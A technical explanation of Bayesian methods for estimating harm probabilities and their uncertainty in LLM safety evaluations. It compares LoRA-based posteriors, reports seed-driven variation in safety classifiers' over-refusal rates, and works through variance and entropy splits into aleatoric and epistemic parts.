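The approach that needs the least compute uses no adapter. The testers run each labelled prompt through the frozen language model once and store the features φ that reach the last layer. They then fit a logistic regression to these features and apply the Laplace approximation. The curvature matrix Λ has the same form as for a small network, with φ in place of the gradient of the score. With 4,096 features, Λ has 16.8 million entries, and a laptop can invert it. Each new prompt takes one run of the language model and a short calculation.

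For example, suppose the testers fix the bias at −2.2, which corresponds to a harm probability of 10%, and give every other weight a prior variance of 1. The training data contain 400 prompts with identical features, scaled to length 1, and 40 of them led to harm. The curvature in the direction of those features is about 400 × 0.09 + 1 = 37, so the score of another such prompt has a standard deviation of 0.16, and the 95% interval for its harm probability is about 7% to 13%. For a prompt whose features are at right angles to these, the curvature is only 1, and the interval is 1.5% to 44%.

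This works only if the frozen model gives unfamiliar prompts features that differ from those of familiar ones, which it may fail to do with the cipher prompt. Fine-tuning the model before fitting the last layer can improve the features, but if the testers use the same labels for both steps, the resulting intervals may be too narrow, because those labels shape the features and then also narrow the posterior over the last layer. Keeping separate labels for fitting the last layer avoids this double use.

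### Laplace-LoRA in four steps

In 2024 Yang and colleagues published Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to the adapter, so that posterior samples can also disagree about the features. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, give the formulas, which amount to four steps:

1. Train the adapter in the ordinary way until it reaches weights θ̂.
2. Estimate the curvature F of the log-likelihood at θ̂. With a zero-centred prior of variance 1/λ on every adapter weight, the posterior covariance is Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹.
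3. Linearise the model around θ̂. If J is the gradient of a new prompt's score with respect to the adapter weights, the score changes by approximately J(θ − θ̂) when the weights move from θ̂ to θ.
4. Sample scores from the bell curve that results, and average their harm probabilities:

$$s \sim N\big(s_{\hat\theta}(x),\; J\,\Sigma\,J^\top\big)$$

If the trained adapter gives a prompt a score of 2.9, its harm probability is 95%. If the score has a variance of 0.1 across the samples, averaging their harm probabilities lowers this to about 94%. With a variance of 4, the average is 86%, and 95% of the samples give harm probabilities between 27% and 99.9%.

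The curvature matrix in step 2 must be compressed, because the full matrix for A alone, which has 32,768 weights, would have over a billion entries. Laplace-LoRA uses Kronecker factorization, with one factor for the inputs of A (4,096 × 4,096) and another for the gradients of its outputs (8 × 8). Together, the two factors have 16.8 million entries.

Linearising saves computation and also removes an artefact of sampling weights directly. Doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged, so every prediction stays the same. Labels therefore can't constrain this trade-off, and the bell curve is wide in the direction that raises B and lowers A. But a straight step in that direction changes the product. A sample with B 50% larger and A 50% smaller has 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the original effect, so sampling weights directly would weaken the adapter. In the linearised model, the same step leaves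 the score unchanged.

Samplawski and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on fine-tuned Qwen3 models and found that it greatly improved calibration on some tasks and made it much worse on others. On a sentence-completion task, it cut the calibration error of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 0.381 to 0.030. On easy science questions, it raised the calibration error of a 14-billion-parameter model from 0.017 to 0.408. The larger model still answered 97% of those questions correctly, so nearly all of its calibration error must come from underconfidence, with an average confidence of roughly 56%.

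One possible reason is that the loss has little curvature around an adapter trained to near-certainty. A label predicted with probability 0.999 adds curvature in proportion to 0.999 × 0.001, so a thousand such labels contribute about as much as four predicted at 0.5. The posterior then stays almost as wide as the prior. A harm model trained mostly on obviously harmless prompts could have the same problem. Laplace-LoRA also needed far more memory than any other method in the tests, and its memory use grew quickly with model size.

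### What the later methods make uncertain

BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) uses mean-field variational inference during training instead of a calculation afterwards. Every entry of A gets its own mean and standard deviation, while B has fixed values:

$$W = W_0 + B\,(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \varepsilon)$$

Here ε is a matrix of standard normal draws, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The training objective is the evidence lower bound, with a factor β multiplying the penalty for moving away from the prior. A β below 1 overcounts the labels, as a cold posterior does, so testers should report β too.

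ScalaBL is much more economical. It keeps both A and B fixed and randomises only r scaling factors between them:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon)\,A$$

At rank 8, each adapted matrix has eight random numbers, compared with 32,768 in BLoB. The adapter has learned eight changes to the matrix, and the posterior samples can differ only in how strongly they apply each one.

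An adapter of rank 1 with two input features shows how using fewer random numbers can understate uncertainty on unfamiliar prompts. Suppose the second feature was zero on every training prompt. In BLoB, its entry in A keeps the prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In ScalaBL, the entry stays at its starting value, say 0.2. On a familiar prompt, both methods might add 2 to the score with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a new prompt with only the second feature present, BLoB adds 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and ScalaBL adds 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.01. ScalaBL's standard deviation is small even though another random start would have changed the 0.2. Real features are rarely constant throughout training, so the difference between the methods is usually smaller.

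C-LoRA (2025) adds small modules that adjust the adapter's uncertainty to each input, whereas the posterior described so far is a single distribution over weights shared by all inputs. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to A after ordinary training, searching for the largest amount that leaves the loss on a reference set, usually the training data, almost unchanged. Its spread therefore depends on a tolerance the designer sets, much as the spread of Monte Carlo dropout depends on the keep rate.

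Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both A and B random, but generate each from a much smaller random matrix U. For A, the rule is

$$A \mid U \sim N\big(T_r\,U\,T_c,\; \lambda^2\Sigma_A\big)$$

The learned matrices T_r and T_c expand U to the size of A, and λ (here a learned noise scale, not the prior precision of Laplace-LoRA) controls the remaining noise. A *normalizing flow*, a learned invertible function, reshapes the bell curve of U, so the posterior need not be symmetric. If all the noise shrinks to zero, the method becomes ordinary LoRA. The method adds about 420,000 parameters and takes roughly 1.2 times as long to train.

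### Results on question answering

Lin and colleagues tested Bayesian-LoRA on six sets of commonsense questions with Llama-2-7B, and on text prediction and mathematics with models of up to 30 billion weights. They report that, in the best cases, it reduced calibration error by 84% and log loss (the negative log of the probability given to the right answer) by 76% compared with ordinary LoRA. They also report competitive accuracy on both familiar and shifted questions.

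They trained with *label smoothing*, which would be risky in a harm model. Their smoothing factor of 0.1 changes yes-or-no labels from 1 to 0.95 and from 0 to 0.05. A model that fitted these labels perfectly would output 5.9% when the true probability of harm is 1%.

Samplawski and colleagues compared nine methods using the same models, four random seeds, and ten posterior samples for each method that uses them. They point out that many popular question sets can't separate the methods well. On one set of hard science questions, an 8-billion-weight model answered 91.2% correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% after it, so an adapter had almost nothing to learn. On such sets, *temperature scaling*, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out labels, often did as well as the Bayesian methods.

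The amount of training data made the clearest difference. Winogrande, the sentence-completion task, offers two possible answers per question and has training sets of several sizes. These are the log losses for the 8-billion-weight model, where lower is better:

| Method | 160 examples | 640 examples | 2,558 examples | 10,234 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
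| The same with temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.99 | 2.37 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

With about 10,000 examples, the methods hardly differ. With a few hundred, which is a realistic number of expert harm labels, the ordinary adapter does very badly. With 160 examples, BLoB and ScalaBL still scored worse than the 0.69 that a model always answering 50% would get, although they picked the right answer about 74% and 73% of the time. Temperature scaling had an advantage because it used a separate set of 30,164 labelled questions. Its single parameter can be estimated from far fewer, but testers with only 160 labels would have to take them from the training set.

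The ensemble did poorly here, although deep ensembles did well in the earlier comparisons on photographs. With 640 examples, it lowered the calibration error only from 0.227 to 0.198, which suggests that the ten adapters made many of the same confident mistakes. They share a frozen model and differ only in small additions to it. Monte Carlo dropout lowered the error only to 0.225. Miok and colleagues applied dropout to hate-speech classifiers in 2019 and 2020, but the results here give little reason to choose it for an adapter.

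A model can also be well calibrated but useless. With 640 Winogrande examples and the smallest language model, BLoB had a calibration error of 0.016, compared with 0.401 for the ordinary adapter. But its accuracy was 50.1%, no better than guessing, while the ordinary adapter reached 57.4%. Similarly, a harm model that gave every prompt the average harm rate would be well calibrated but couldn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

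### Results under distribution shift

Samplawski and colleagues also trained adapters on elementary science questions and tested them on five more advanced subjects. With an ordinary adapter, the smallest model answered 27% of the physics questions correctly, against 25% for guessing, and had a calibration error of 0.379. Temperature scaling reduced that error to 0.193, and BLoB reduced it to 0.161. BLoB had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling in three of the five subjects and a higher one in the other two.

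In another test, the team added increasing noise to medical scans and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. Ordinary adapters remained confident in their wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain of theirs. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

Temperature scaling can't replace a posterior because it gives one score per prompt and no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Calibration error and log loss don't show that this estimate is missing, because they are computed only from the final probability.

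Another of the benchmark's tests does use a measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information. Each method started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly chose ten more to label. The Bayesian methods chose examples by mutual information, and the ordinary adapters by total uncertainty. When the task was matching plots to equations, every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower log loss than the ordinary adapters. Some of this advantage may come from better predictions with few labels rather than from better choices of examples, since the comparison changes both. ScalaBL did especially well, and its developers include several members of the benchmark team.

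The tasks in both papers are mostly multiple-choice questions, along with text prediction and mathematics, and none is about harm. A multiple-choice question has one correct answer, so almost all the uncertainty about it is epistemic, whereas a harm label may depend on the evaluated system's random choices and on the rater. A method could do well on all these questions and still treat disagreement between raters as epistemic uncertainty, so these results do not show whether the gains carry over to harm models.

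### Retraining a safety classifier with another seed

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on how much the training run itself matters for a harm classifier. The team trained models of 400 million weights to label prompts safe or unsafe, and repeated most configurations with 15 random seeds. The seeds changed the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights, while the 29,095 training prompts stayed the same.

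The team then measured the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe, on 15,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't. These prompts came from a different source than the training data. The table shows results for the four configurations with a classification layer. An encoder reads the prompt in both directions, and a decoder reads it from left to right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

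| Model | Weights trained | Balanced accuracy on familiar prompts (standard deviation across seeds) | Over-refusal rate (standard deviation across seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | All | 84.6% (0.4 points) | 27.1% (8.8 points) |
| Encoder | LoRA adapter | 82.6% (2.0 points) | 37.9% (19.6 points) |
| Decoder | All | 80.8% (0.9 points) | 53.3% (15.0 points) |
| Decoder | LoRA adapter | 78.0% (1.8 points) | 61.7% (15.5 points) |

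In the four other configurations, where the decoder wrote its verdict as text, the standard deviation of the over-refusal rate was between 12.9 and 18.5 points. Across all eight configurations, it ranged from 8.8 to 19.6 points, while the spread on familiar prompts never exceeded about 2 points. A developer who trained the LoRA encoder once might get an over-refusal rate of 18% or 58%, each one standard deviation from the mean, and could tell almost nothing about that rate from the model's accuracy on familiar prompts.

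Some runs must have been stricter than others on thousands of prompts at once. With 15,000 prompts and a rate of 38%, sampling error is only about 0.4 points, too small to explain the differences between runs. Independent disagreements about individual prompts would largely cancel in the overall rate. The difference in strictness is only partly visible in balanced accuracy, because a stricter classifier catches more unsafe prompts but also wrongly flags more safe ones.

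The measured rate is still accurate for a single classifier already in use, because its weights no longer change. Variation across seeds matters when the developer retrains the classifier or when someone compares two training methods using one run of each. With a standard deviation of 19.6 points, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 28 points. Averaging 16 runs would reduce the standard error of the mean to 4.9 points.

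These figures come from a preprint by authors affiliated with Fiddler AI, a vendor in this field, and cover only small models trained on one dataset. A poorly chosen learning rate may also explain some of the variation. The LoRA encoder was trained at four times the rate that a later search selected, and the better rate cut its standard deviation on familiar prompts from 2.0 to 0.65 points. But the fully fine-tuned encoder was much less sensitive to the learning rate, and its over-refusal rate still varied by 8.8 points.

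From a Bayesian point of view, the runs are members of a deep ensemble. Their disagreement suggests epistemic uncertainty about prompts that look harmful, because the training labels did not determine how strict a classifier should be on them. The ensemble would still miss errors that its members share. An 8-billion-weight model that Alderete and colleagues only prompted for a verdict flagged under 3% of the harmless prompts and caught 95% of a control set of toxic ones. The trained classifiers flagged between 27% and 66% of the harmless prompts on average. Averaging more seeds of the same configuration would estimate that rate more precisely, but the rate would still be far too high.

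A posterior over one model's weights also does not cover other ways of training that model. Training the LoRA decoder to write a sentence of explanation after its verdict cut the average over-refusal rate from 66% to 29%. The explanation came after the verdict and could not influence it at test time, so the change must have come from training.

A single run of BLoB or Laplace-LoRA also depends on its seed, and its posterior may describe only the neighbourhood of the weights that run reached. To check this, testers can calculate the over-refusal rate on unfamiliar prompts for each posterior sample from one run, then retrain with several seeds and compare the spread within a run to the spread between runs. If the rate varies by 2 percentage points within a run and by 15 between runs, the posterior leaves out most of the uncertainty about how strict the classifier is. Testers should then combine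 samples from several runs.

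## Computing the epistemic and aleatoric parts

Whichever approximation the testers choose, it gives them K harm probabilities for each prompt, p₁ to p_K, one from each posterior sample. Their average, p̄, is the posterior predictive harm probability. Testers can use either of two formulas, one based on variance and the other on entropy, to split the uncertainty around p̄ into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

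### The variance split

Since the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), someone who knows only the average faces a total variance of p̄(1 − p̄). If they learned that posterior sample k was the right one, the variance would become p_k(1 − p_k). The average of these values over the samples is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the harm probabilities themselves is the epistemic part:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K p_k(1-p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K (p_k-\bar p)^2$$

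The first term on the right equals p̄ minus the average of p², and the second equals the average of p² minus p̄². Adding them cancels the average of p² and leaves p̄ − p̄², which is the total.

Suppose four posterior samples give the cipher prompt harm probabilities of 0.02, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.98. The mean is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Each sample has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and this is the aleatoric part. Each sample lies 0.48 from the mean, so the epistemic part is 0.48² = 0.2304, which matches the 0.23 from the formula for pairs of labels.

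### The entropy split

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

$$h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the *bit*, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and the same coin has 0.693 nats. The split has the same form as before:

$$h(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K h(p_k) + I$$

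The mean entropy of the samples is the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the samples' predictions from the mean prediction:

$$I = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \left[p_k\log\frac{p_k}{\bar p} + (1-p_k)\log\frac{1-p_k}{1-\bar p}\right]$$

Splitting each logarithm into two shows this. The terms with log p_k and log(1 − p_k) add up to minus the mean entropy. In the remaining terms, p_k averages to p̄, which gives h(p̄). Because a divergence is never negative, I is never negative either, and it is zero only if all the samples give the same probability.

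On the cipher prompt, the total is 1 bit. Each sample has an entropy of 0.14 bits, and the mutual information is the remaining 0.86 bits.

### From posterior samples to numbers

The calculation takes five steps:

1. Run the prompt through each posterior sample, convert each score to a harm probability, and store all K of them.
2. Average the probabilities to get p̄.
3. Calculate the total, p̄(1 − p̄) or h(p̄).
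4. Apply the same function to each p_k separately and average the results. This is the aleatoric part.
5. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total to get the epistemic part.

Step 2 needs to apply the logistic function to each score before averaging. Suppose four samples give a prompt a harm probability of 0.01 and a fifth gives 0.26. The mean probability is 0.06, but averaging the scores first would give 0.02. Steps 3 and 4 also need a rule that sets the entropy to zero when a probability is exactly 0 or 1, because the formula would otherwise take the logarithm of zero.

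| Posterior samples | Mean | Variance: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Entropy in bits: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 four times | 0.5 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 | 1 = 1 + 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.25 = 0.0196 + 0.2304 | 1 = 0.14 + 0.86 |
| 0.01 four times, 0.26 once | 0.06 | 0.0564 = 0.0464 + 0.01 | 0.33 = 0.23 + 0.10 |

The probly package from Hofman and colleagues calculates both kinds of score from a set of posterior samples. Testers who use ready-made software should check how it treats the two classes. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for problems with many classes that calculates a variance for each label and adds them up. If "harmful" and "harmless" count as two labels, the same variance is counted twice, and the total for the cipher prompt is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

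### Why disagreement about rare harms looks small

In the last row of the table, the risk estimate from one sample is 26 times as high as the estimates from the others. Yet the epistemic variance is only 0.01, which is 18% of the total and 23 times smaller than on the cipher prompt. Testers who ranked prompts by epistemic variance would put this one far down the list, although its harm probability might be 1% or 26%.

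The logistic function causes much of this. It is steep in the middle and almost flat near 0 and 1, so the same uncertainty about the score produces much less spread in the probability when harm is rare. If the score has a small variance v around a value that corresponds to probability p, then approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx [p(1-p)]^2\,v, \qquad I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,v \;\text{ nats}$$

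When p falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and v stays the same, the epistemic variance falls by a factor of about 640, but the mutual information falls by a factor of only 25. Entropy is therefore better for comparing prompts whose harm rates differ widely. In the table, the epistemic share for the rare-harm prompt is 30% measured in bits and 18% measured as variance.

Users of the Laplace method can also use the variance approximation as a shortcut, because the method gives a mean and a variance for the score rather than a list of samples. In the one-parameter model with 3 harmful outputs in 20, p = 0.15 and v = 0.39, so the epistemic variance is roughly 0.0064, compared with 0.0061 from the exact posterior. The approximation is inaccurate when v is large, so drawing a thousand scores from the bell curve and following the five steps is safer.

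For rare harms, the square root of the epistemic variance is easier to interpret than the variance itself. On the rare-harm prompt it is 0.1, which is larger than the mean of 0.06, so the estimate is very uncertain. This is hard to see from comparing the epistemic variance of 0.01 with the aleatoric variance of 0.0464.

### Counting the epistemic part twice

The total variance is p̄(1 − p̄), which already includes the epistemic part, so adding the variance of the samples to it counts that part twice. This mistake is easy to make because p̄(1 − p̄) looks like the variance of a coin toss and can be mistaken for the aleatoric part alone.

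Long makes this mistake in equation 11 of *Embracing Ambiguity* (January 2026 version). The equation calculates the total predictive variance of a yes-or-no label by adding the epistemic variance to p̄(1 − p̄), which is described there as intrinsic variability. On the cipher prompt this gives 0.2304 + 0.25 = 0.48, but the variance of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 0.25. The correct second term is the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 here. The error is negligible when the samples nearly agree, so a test on familiar prompts would probably not reveal it.

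The same paper proposes a quick check that treats a setting of the evaluated system as safe if p̄ plus some multiple of the total standard deviation is below a limit. Correcting the double count would not fix this check. If the harm probability is known to be exactly 1%, the total standard deviation is √0.0099, or about 0.1, so with a multiple of 1 the check compares 11% with the limit, however many labels the testers have. For a limit on the harm probability, the check should use only the epistemic standard deviation.

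Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) make a related slip that is harder to spot. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, they estimate both parts from a single trained network, without posterior samples. Their aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p) at the trained weights. They derive it by assuming that the network's p equals the posterior mean, but under that assumption p(1 − p) is the total variance. Their derivation stops at the first-order term of an expansion. The next term is minus the variance of p, which is the epistemic part they would need to subtract to get the aleatoric part.

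Their epistemic estimate is the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to the weights. This treats every weight as equally uncertain, which avoids estimating a covariance matrix from training data that only the language model's developer has. The estimate omits an unknown constant factor, so it can be used to rank prompts by epistemic uncertainty but not to calculate what share of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

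### How few samples limit the split

Deep ensembles often have only five or ten members. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that with so few posterior samples, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible, whatever the samples predict.

With C classes and N samples, the total uncertainty is at most log C, and the mutual information lies between 0 and log min(C, N). For a binary harm event and five samples, both upper limits are log 2, or 0.693 nats, which excludes very little. The values are more tightly restricted when the aleatoric part is small. It can be zero only if every sample gives a harm probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the mean of the five samples must be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. At any other mean, at least one sample gives a probability strictly between 0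 and 1, and the aleatoric part is positive.

For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove which samples minimize the aleatoric part for a given mean. If two samples lie strictly between 0 and 1, lowering the smaller and raising the other by the same tiny amount leaves the mean and the total uncertainty unchanged. Because the entropy curve is concave, this lowers the two samples' combined entropy. The minimizing set therefore has at most one sample strictly between 0 and 1, which contributes its entropy divided by N, at most log(2)/N. For three or more classes, the corresponding claim is still a conjecture supported by simulations, but a yes-or-no harm event needs only the two-class result.

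The restriction is severe for rare harms. If five samples have a mean of 0.02, their harm probabilities add up to 0.1. They disagree most when four are 0 and one is 0.1. The aleatoric part is then h(0.1)/5 = 0.065 nats, out of a total of h(0.02) = 0.098. At least two thirds of the uncertainty will therefore count as aleatoric, however much the samples disagree. More samples relax the limit:

| Posterior samples | Strongest disagreement with a mean of 0.02 | Smallest aleatoric part (nats) | Largest epistemic part (nats) |
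|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One at 0.1, the rest at 0 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| 10 | One at 0.2, the rest at 0 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 20 | One at 0.4, the rest at 0 | 0.034 | 0.064 |
| 50 | One at 1, the rest at 0 | 0 | 0.098 |

With five samples, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part whenever the mean harm probability is below about 7%, which covers most prompts in a typical safety evaluation. Christensen and colleagues analyse only entropy, but the same argument works for variance because p(1 − p) is also concave, and the limit is even tighter. Five samples with a mean of 0.02 have a total variance of 0.0196, of which at least 0.018, or 92%, is aleatoric.

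Suppose the full posterior assigns a 98% probability to a prompt being perfectly safe and 2% to it always leading to harm. All the uncertainty is then epistemic. About 90% of the time, five independent draws will all give a risk of zero, so the estimated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty will both be zero. If one of the five gives a risk of 100%, the estimated risk is 20%, ten times too high. In either case, the true split can't be calculated from the five numbers.

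The *jackknife* reduces the tendency of small ensembles to underestimate mutual information, by repeating the calculation with each sample left out in turn:

$$I_{\text{corrected}} = K\,I - (K-1)\times(\text{average of the } K \text{ leave-one-out values})$$

The jackknife correction needs no further runs of the network. It raises the mutual information on the rare-harm prompt from 0.10 to 0.14 bits. On the cipher prompt it gives 1.08 bits, which is above the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. For variance, the jackknife amounts to dividing by K − 1 instead of K, as Long does. This also overshoots on the cipher prompt, where the epistemic part becomes 0.307, although the total variance cannot exceed 0.25. If the samples are independent draws, the correction is right on average for variance and approximately right on average for mutual information. It can be far off for a single prompt,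 so it is more useful for averages over many prompts.

Christensen and colleagues checked the theory on image classifiers with 4 to 41 million weights, trained on photographs and handwritten digits. With both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, the predictions stayed within the theory's limits. As they added networks to an ensemble, the epistemic share of the uncertainty rose. Much of this rise seems to come from the estimator, because the average epistemic uncertainty was mostly flat after the jackknife correction. In larger networks, both the epistemic and aleatoric parts were smaller, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest.

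They link this fall to the limits on small samples. Larger networks make more confident predictions, so more inputs are in the region where the aleatoric part must be the larger one. This is a plausible partial explanation, and they claim no more than that. The limits determine which values are possible, but they don't explain why the members of an ensemble of large networks agree so closely.

A harm model should use more posterior samples when drawing them takes little compute, as with a last-layer Laplace approximation. When training more networks would take too much compute, Christensen and colleagues suggest drawing several samples around each ensemble member, but they have not tested this.

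### Objections to mutual information

Mutual information may be the wrong measure even with unlimited samples. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) list properties that any good measure should have and argue that the entropy split lacks several of them.

Wimmer and colleagues' main complaint is that mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy split, measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. If every harm probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the testers seem to know nothing, so epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum. The split instead gives 0.28 bits of epistemic and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 bit when 0 and 1 are equally plausible and all other values are ruled out, which Wimmer and colleagues regard as a state of considerable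 knowledge.

They also expect epistemic uncertainty to stay the same if the whole distribution moves up or down without changing shape, but mutual information changes. For harm probabilities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 they report 0.04 bits, and for the range from 0.45 to 0.85 they report 0.08. The second figure appears to be a mistake, since evaluating the integral gives 0.043. Mutual information still changes with the corrected figure, but very little in this example.

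The same gap between two sampled probabilities gives higher mutual information near zero, where harm evaluations usually operate. Samples at 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.029 bits, while samples at 0.01 and 0.21 have 0.089 bits. This looks like an advantage, because the difference between a 1% and a 21% risk usually matters more to testers than the difference between 40% and 60%.

Mutual information always rises when the distribution spreads out around the same mean, contrary to another criticism of the measure. Spreading out leaves h(p̄) unchanged and lowers the mean entropy, because the entropy curve bends downwards, so the difference between them grows. In the example that Wimmer and colleagues give, the mean changes from 0.7 to 0.5, and mutual information still rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. Sale and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, later listed this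 property among those that entropy satisfies, but Grünefeld and colleagues repeated the criticism in 2026.

The total also has a weakness. It depends only on the mean, so it is 1 bit for the familiar prompt, the cipher prompt and complete ignorance.

The last objection is that the two parts should not be added at all. The aleatoric part is an average over current beliefs, so it can be far from the true noise when those beliefs are vague. If a tester knows nothing about a prompt, its true aleatoric uncertainty could be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit, yet the formula gives 0.72. In three of the four cases Wimmer and colleagues tested, the aleatoric estimate fell as training data grew, although more data does not change the noise. They argue that ideal measures of the two parts could not sum to the total, because the total and the epistemic part should both be at their maximum before any data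 arrive. If those two share a scale, nothing is left for the aleatoric part, even if the outcome is truly random.

### Variance, distances and scoring rules

Sale and colleagues propose the variance split as a remedy. Variance is unaffected by a shift, so it meets that objection. It doesn't meet the one about ignorance, as their own theorem acknowledges, and Grünefeld and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that it avoids all the violations. The table compares three measures of epistemic uncertainty on the disputed cases:

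| Plausible harm probabilities | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | Distance to the nearest single value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.28 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Exactly 0 or exactly 1, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7, equally likely | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| Anything from 0.45 to 0.85, equally likely | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.10 |

The total variance also depends only on the mean, so the same objection applies, and the aleatoric variance depends on current beliefs as much as the mean entropy does. Variance is unaffected by shifts but less sensitive to rare harms. The choice between variance and entropy measures may matter little in practice. Sale and colleagues used ensembles of five models to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. On one pair of datasets, variance scored 0.761 and mutual information 0.760, where 0.5 is guessing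 and 1 is perfect. The scores were also close on three other pairs.

Each label has its own variance, which is also useful when an evaluation covers several kinds of harm. In an example from *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty about an ambiguous handwritten digit was low for the label 4 but high for 2 and 6, so more pictures of 2s and 6s would have helped. Similarly, a harm model might have low epistemic uncertainty about whether a reply leaks private data but high epistemic uncertainty about whether it gives dangerous medical advice.

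The distances in the last column follow *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), an earlier paper with the same main title, which sets out its own criteria and builds measures that satisfy them. It uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. For a harm probability, a natural epistemic measure of this kind is the average distance from the posterior samples to their median. Shifts do not change this measure, but like variance, it is larger for the two extremes than for complete ignorance.

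Distances avoid the objection to adding, because the parts don't have to sum to the total. On the rare-harm prompt, the epistemic part, which is the average distance from the samples to their median, is 0.05. The aleatoric part, the average distance from each sample to the nearer of 0 and 1, is 0.06. The total, the average distance to 0, which means certainly harmless, is also 0.06. The disagreement between samples is much more visible here than in the variance split, but testers can no longer say what share of the uncertainty is epistemic.

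Another way to defend the original formulas is to derive them from a betting problem. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r and pays (r − H)² when the label H is revealed. If they know the true harm probability p, their best report is p, and they expect to pay p(1 − p). If they have only the posterior, their best report is p̄, and they expect to pay p̄(1 − p̄). The expected saving from learning p is the variance of p. If the forecaster instead pays minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual label, the same steps produce the entropy, the mean entropy and the mutual information. Both payments are *proper scoring rules*, which means that honest reporting minimises the expected payment.

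Sale and colleagues use this argument to justify adding the parts. Epistemic uncertainty is by definition the expected reduction in loss from learning p, and aleatoric uncertainty is the loss the forecaster expects to remain, so the two automatically sum to the total. The aleatoric part need not equal the true noise. The argument also greatly weakens the objection about ignorance. Learning p removes the forecaster's entire expected loss when only 0 and 1 are plausible, but when every value is equally plausible it removes only a third under squared error and 28% under the logarithmic rule. The larger figure for the two extremes is therefore appropriate for testers who want to know what they would gain by learning p. It will not satisfy someone who wants to measure ignorance itself, which Wimmer and colleagues suggest may require something other than a single probability distribution over p.

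*Subjective Risk Decomposition* extends the argument to other scoring rules and recovers many published measures, including both splits. On this view, each measure follows from a choice of loss, so they are not competing definitions. The paper favours losses that react strongly when predicted probabilities are near 0 and 1, such as log loss but not squared error. This is consistent with the advantage of mutual information for rare harms, and it means that sensitivity to a shift follows from the chosen loss and is not a flaw.

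The derivation also adds a third term, for the gap between the harm model and reality. Under squared error, with p\* as the true harm probability, the full sum is

$$(\bar p-p^*)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K p_k(1-p_k)$$

Suppose that every posterior sample gives the cipher prompt a harm probability of 0.02, but the true probability p\* is 0.98. The epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.0196, so the prompt would look almost certainly safe and well understood under either split. The first term is 0.92. It depends on p\*, so testers cannot calculate it from the posterior samples and can estimate it only by running the prompt and labelling the results.

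## Testing whether the two parts mean what they claim

Comparing posterior samples can't expose an error they all share, so testers have to check a harm model against labels held out of training. Five tests cover the harm probability, its two uncertainty parts and the relation between them. Calibration comes first because both parts are calculated from the harm probabilities and can't be trusted if those probabilities are badly off.

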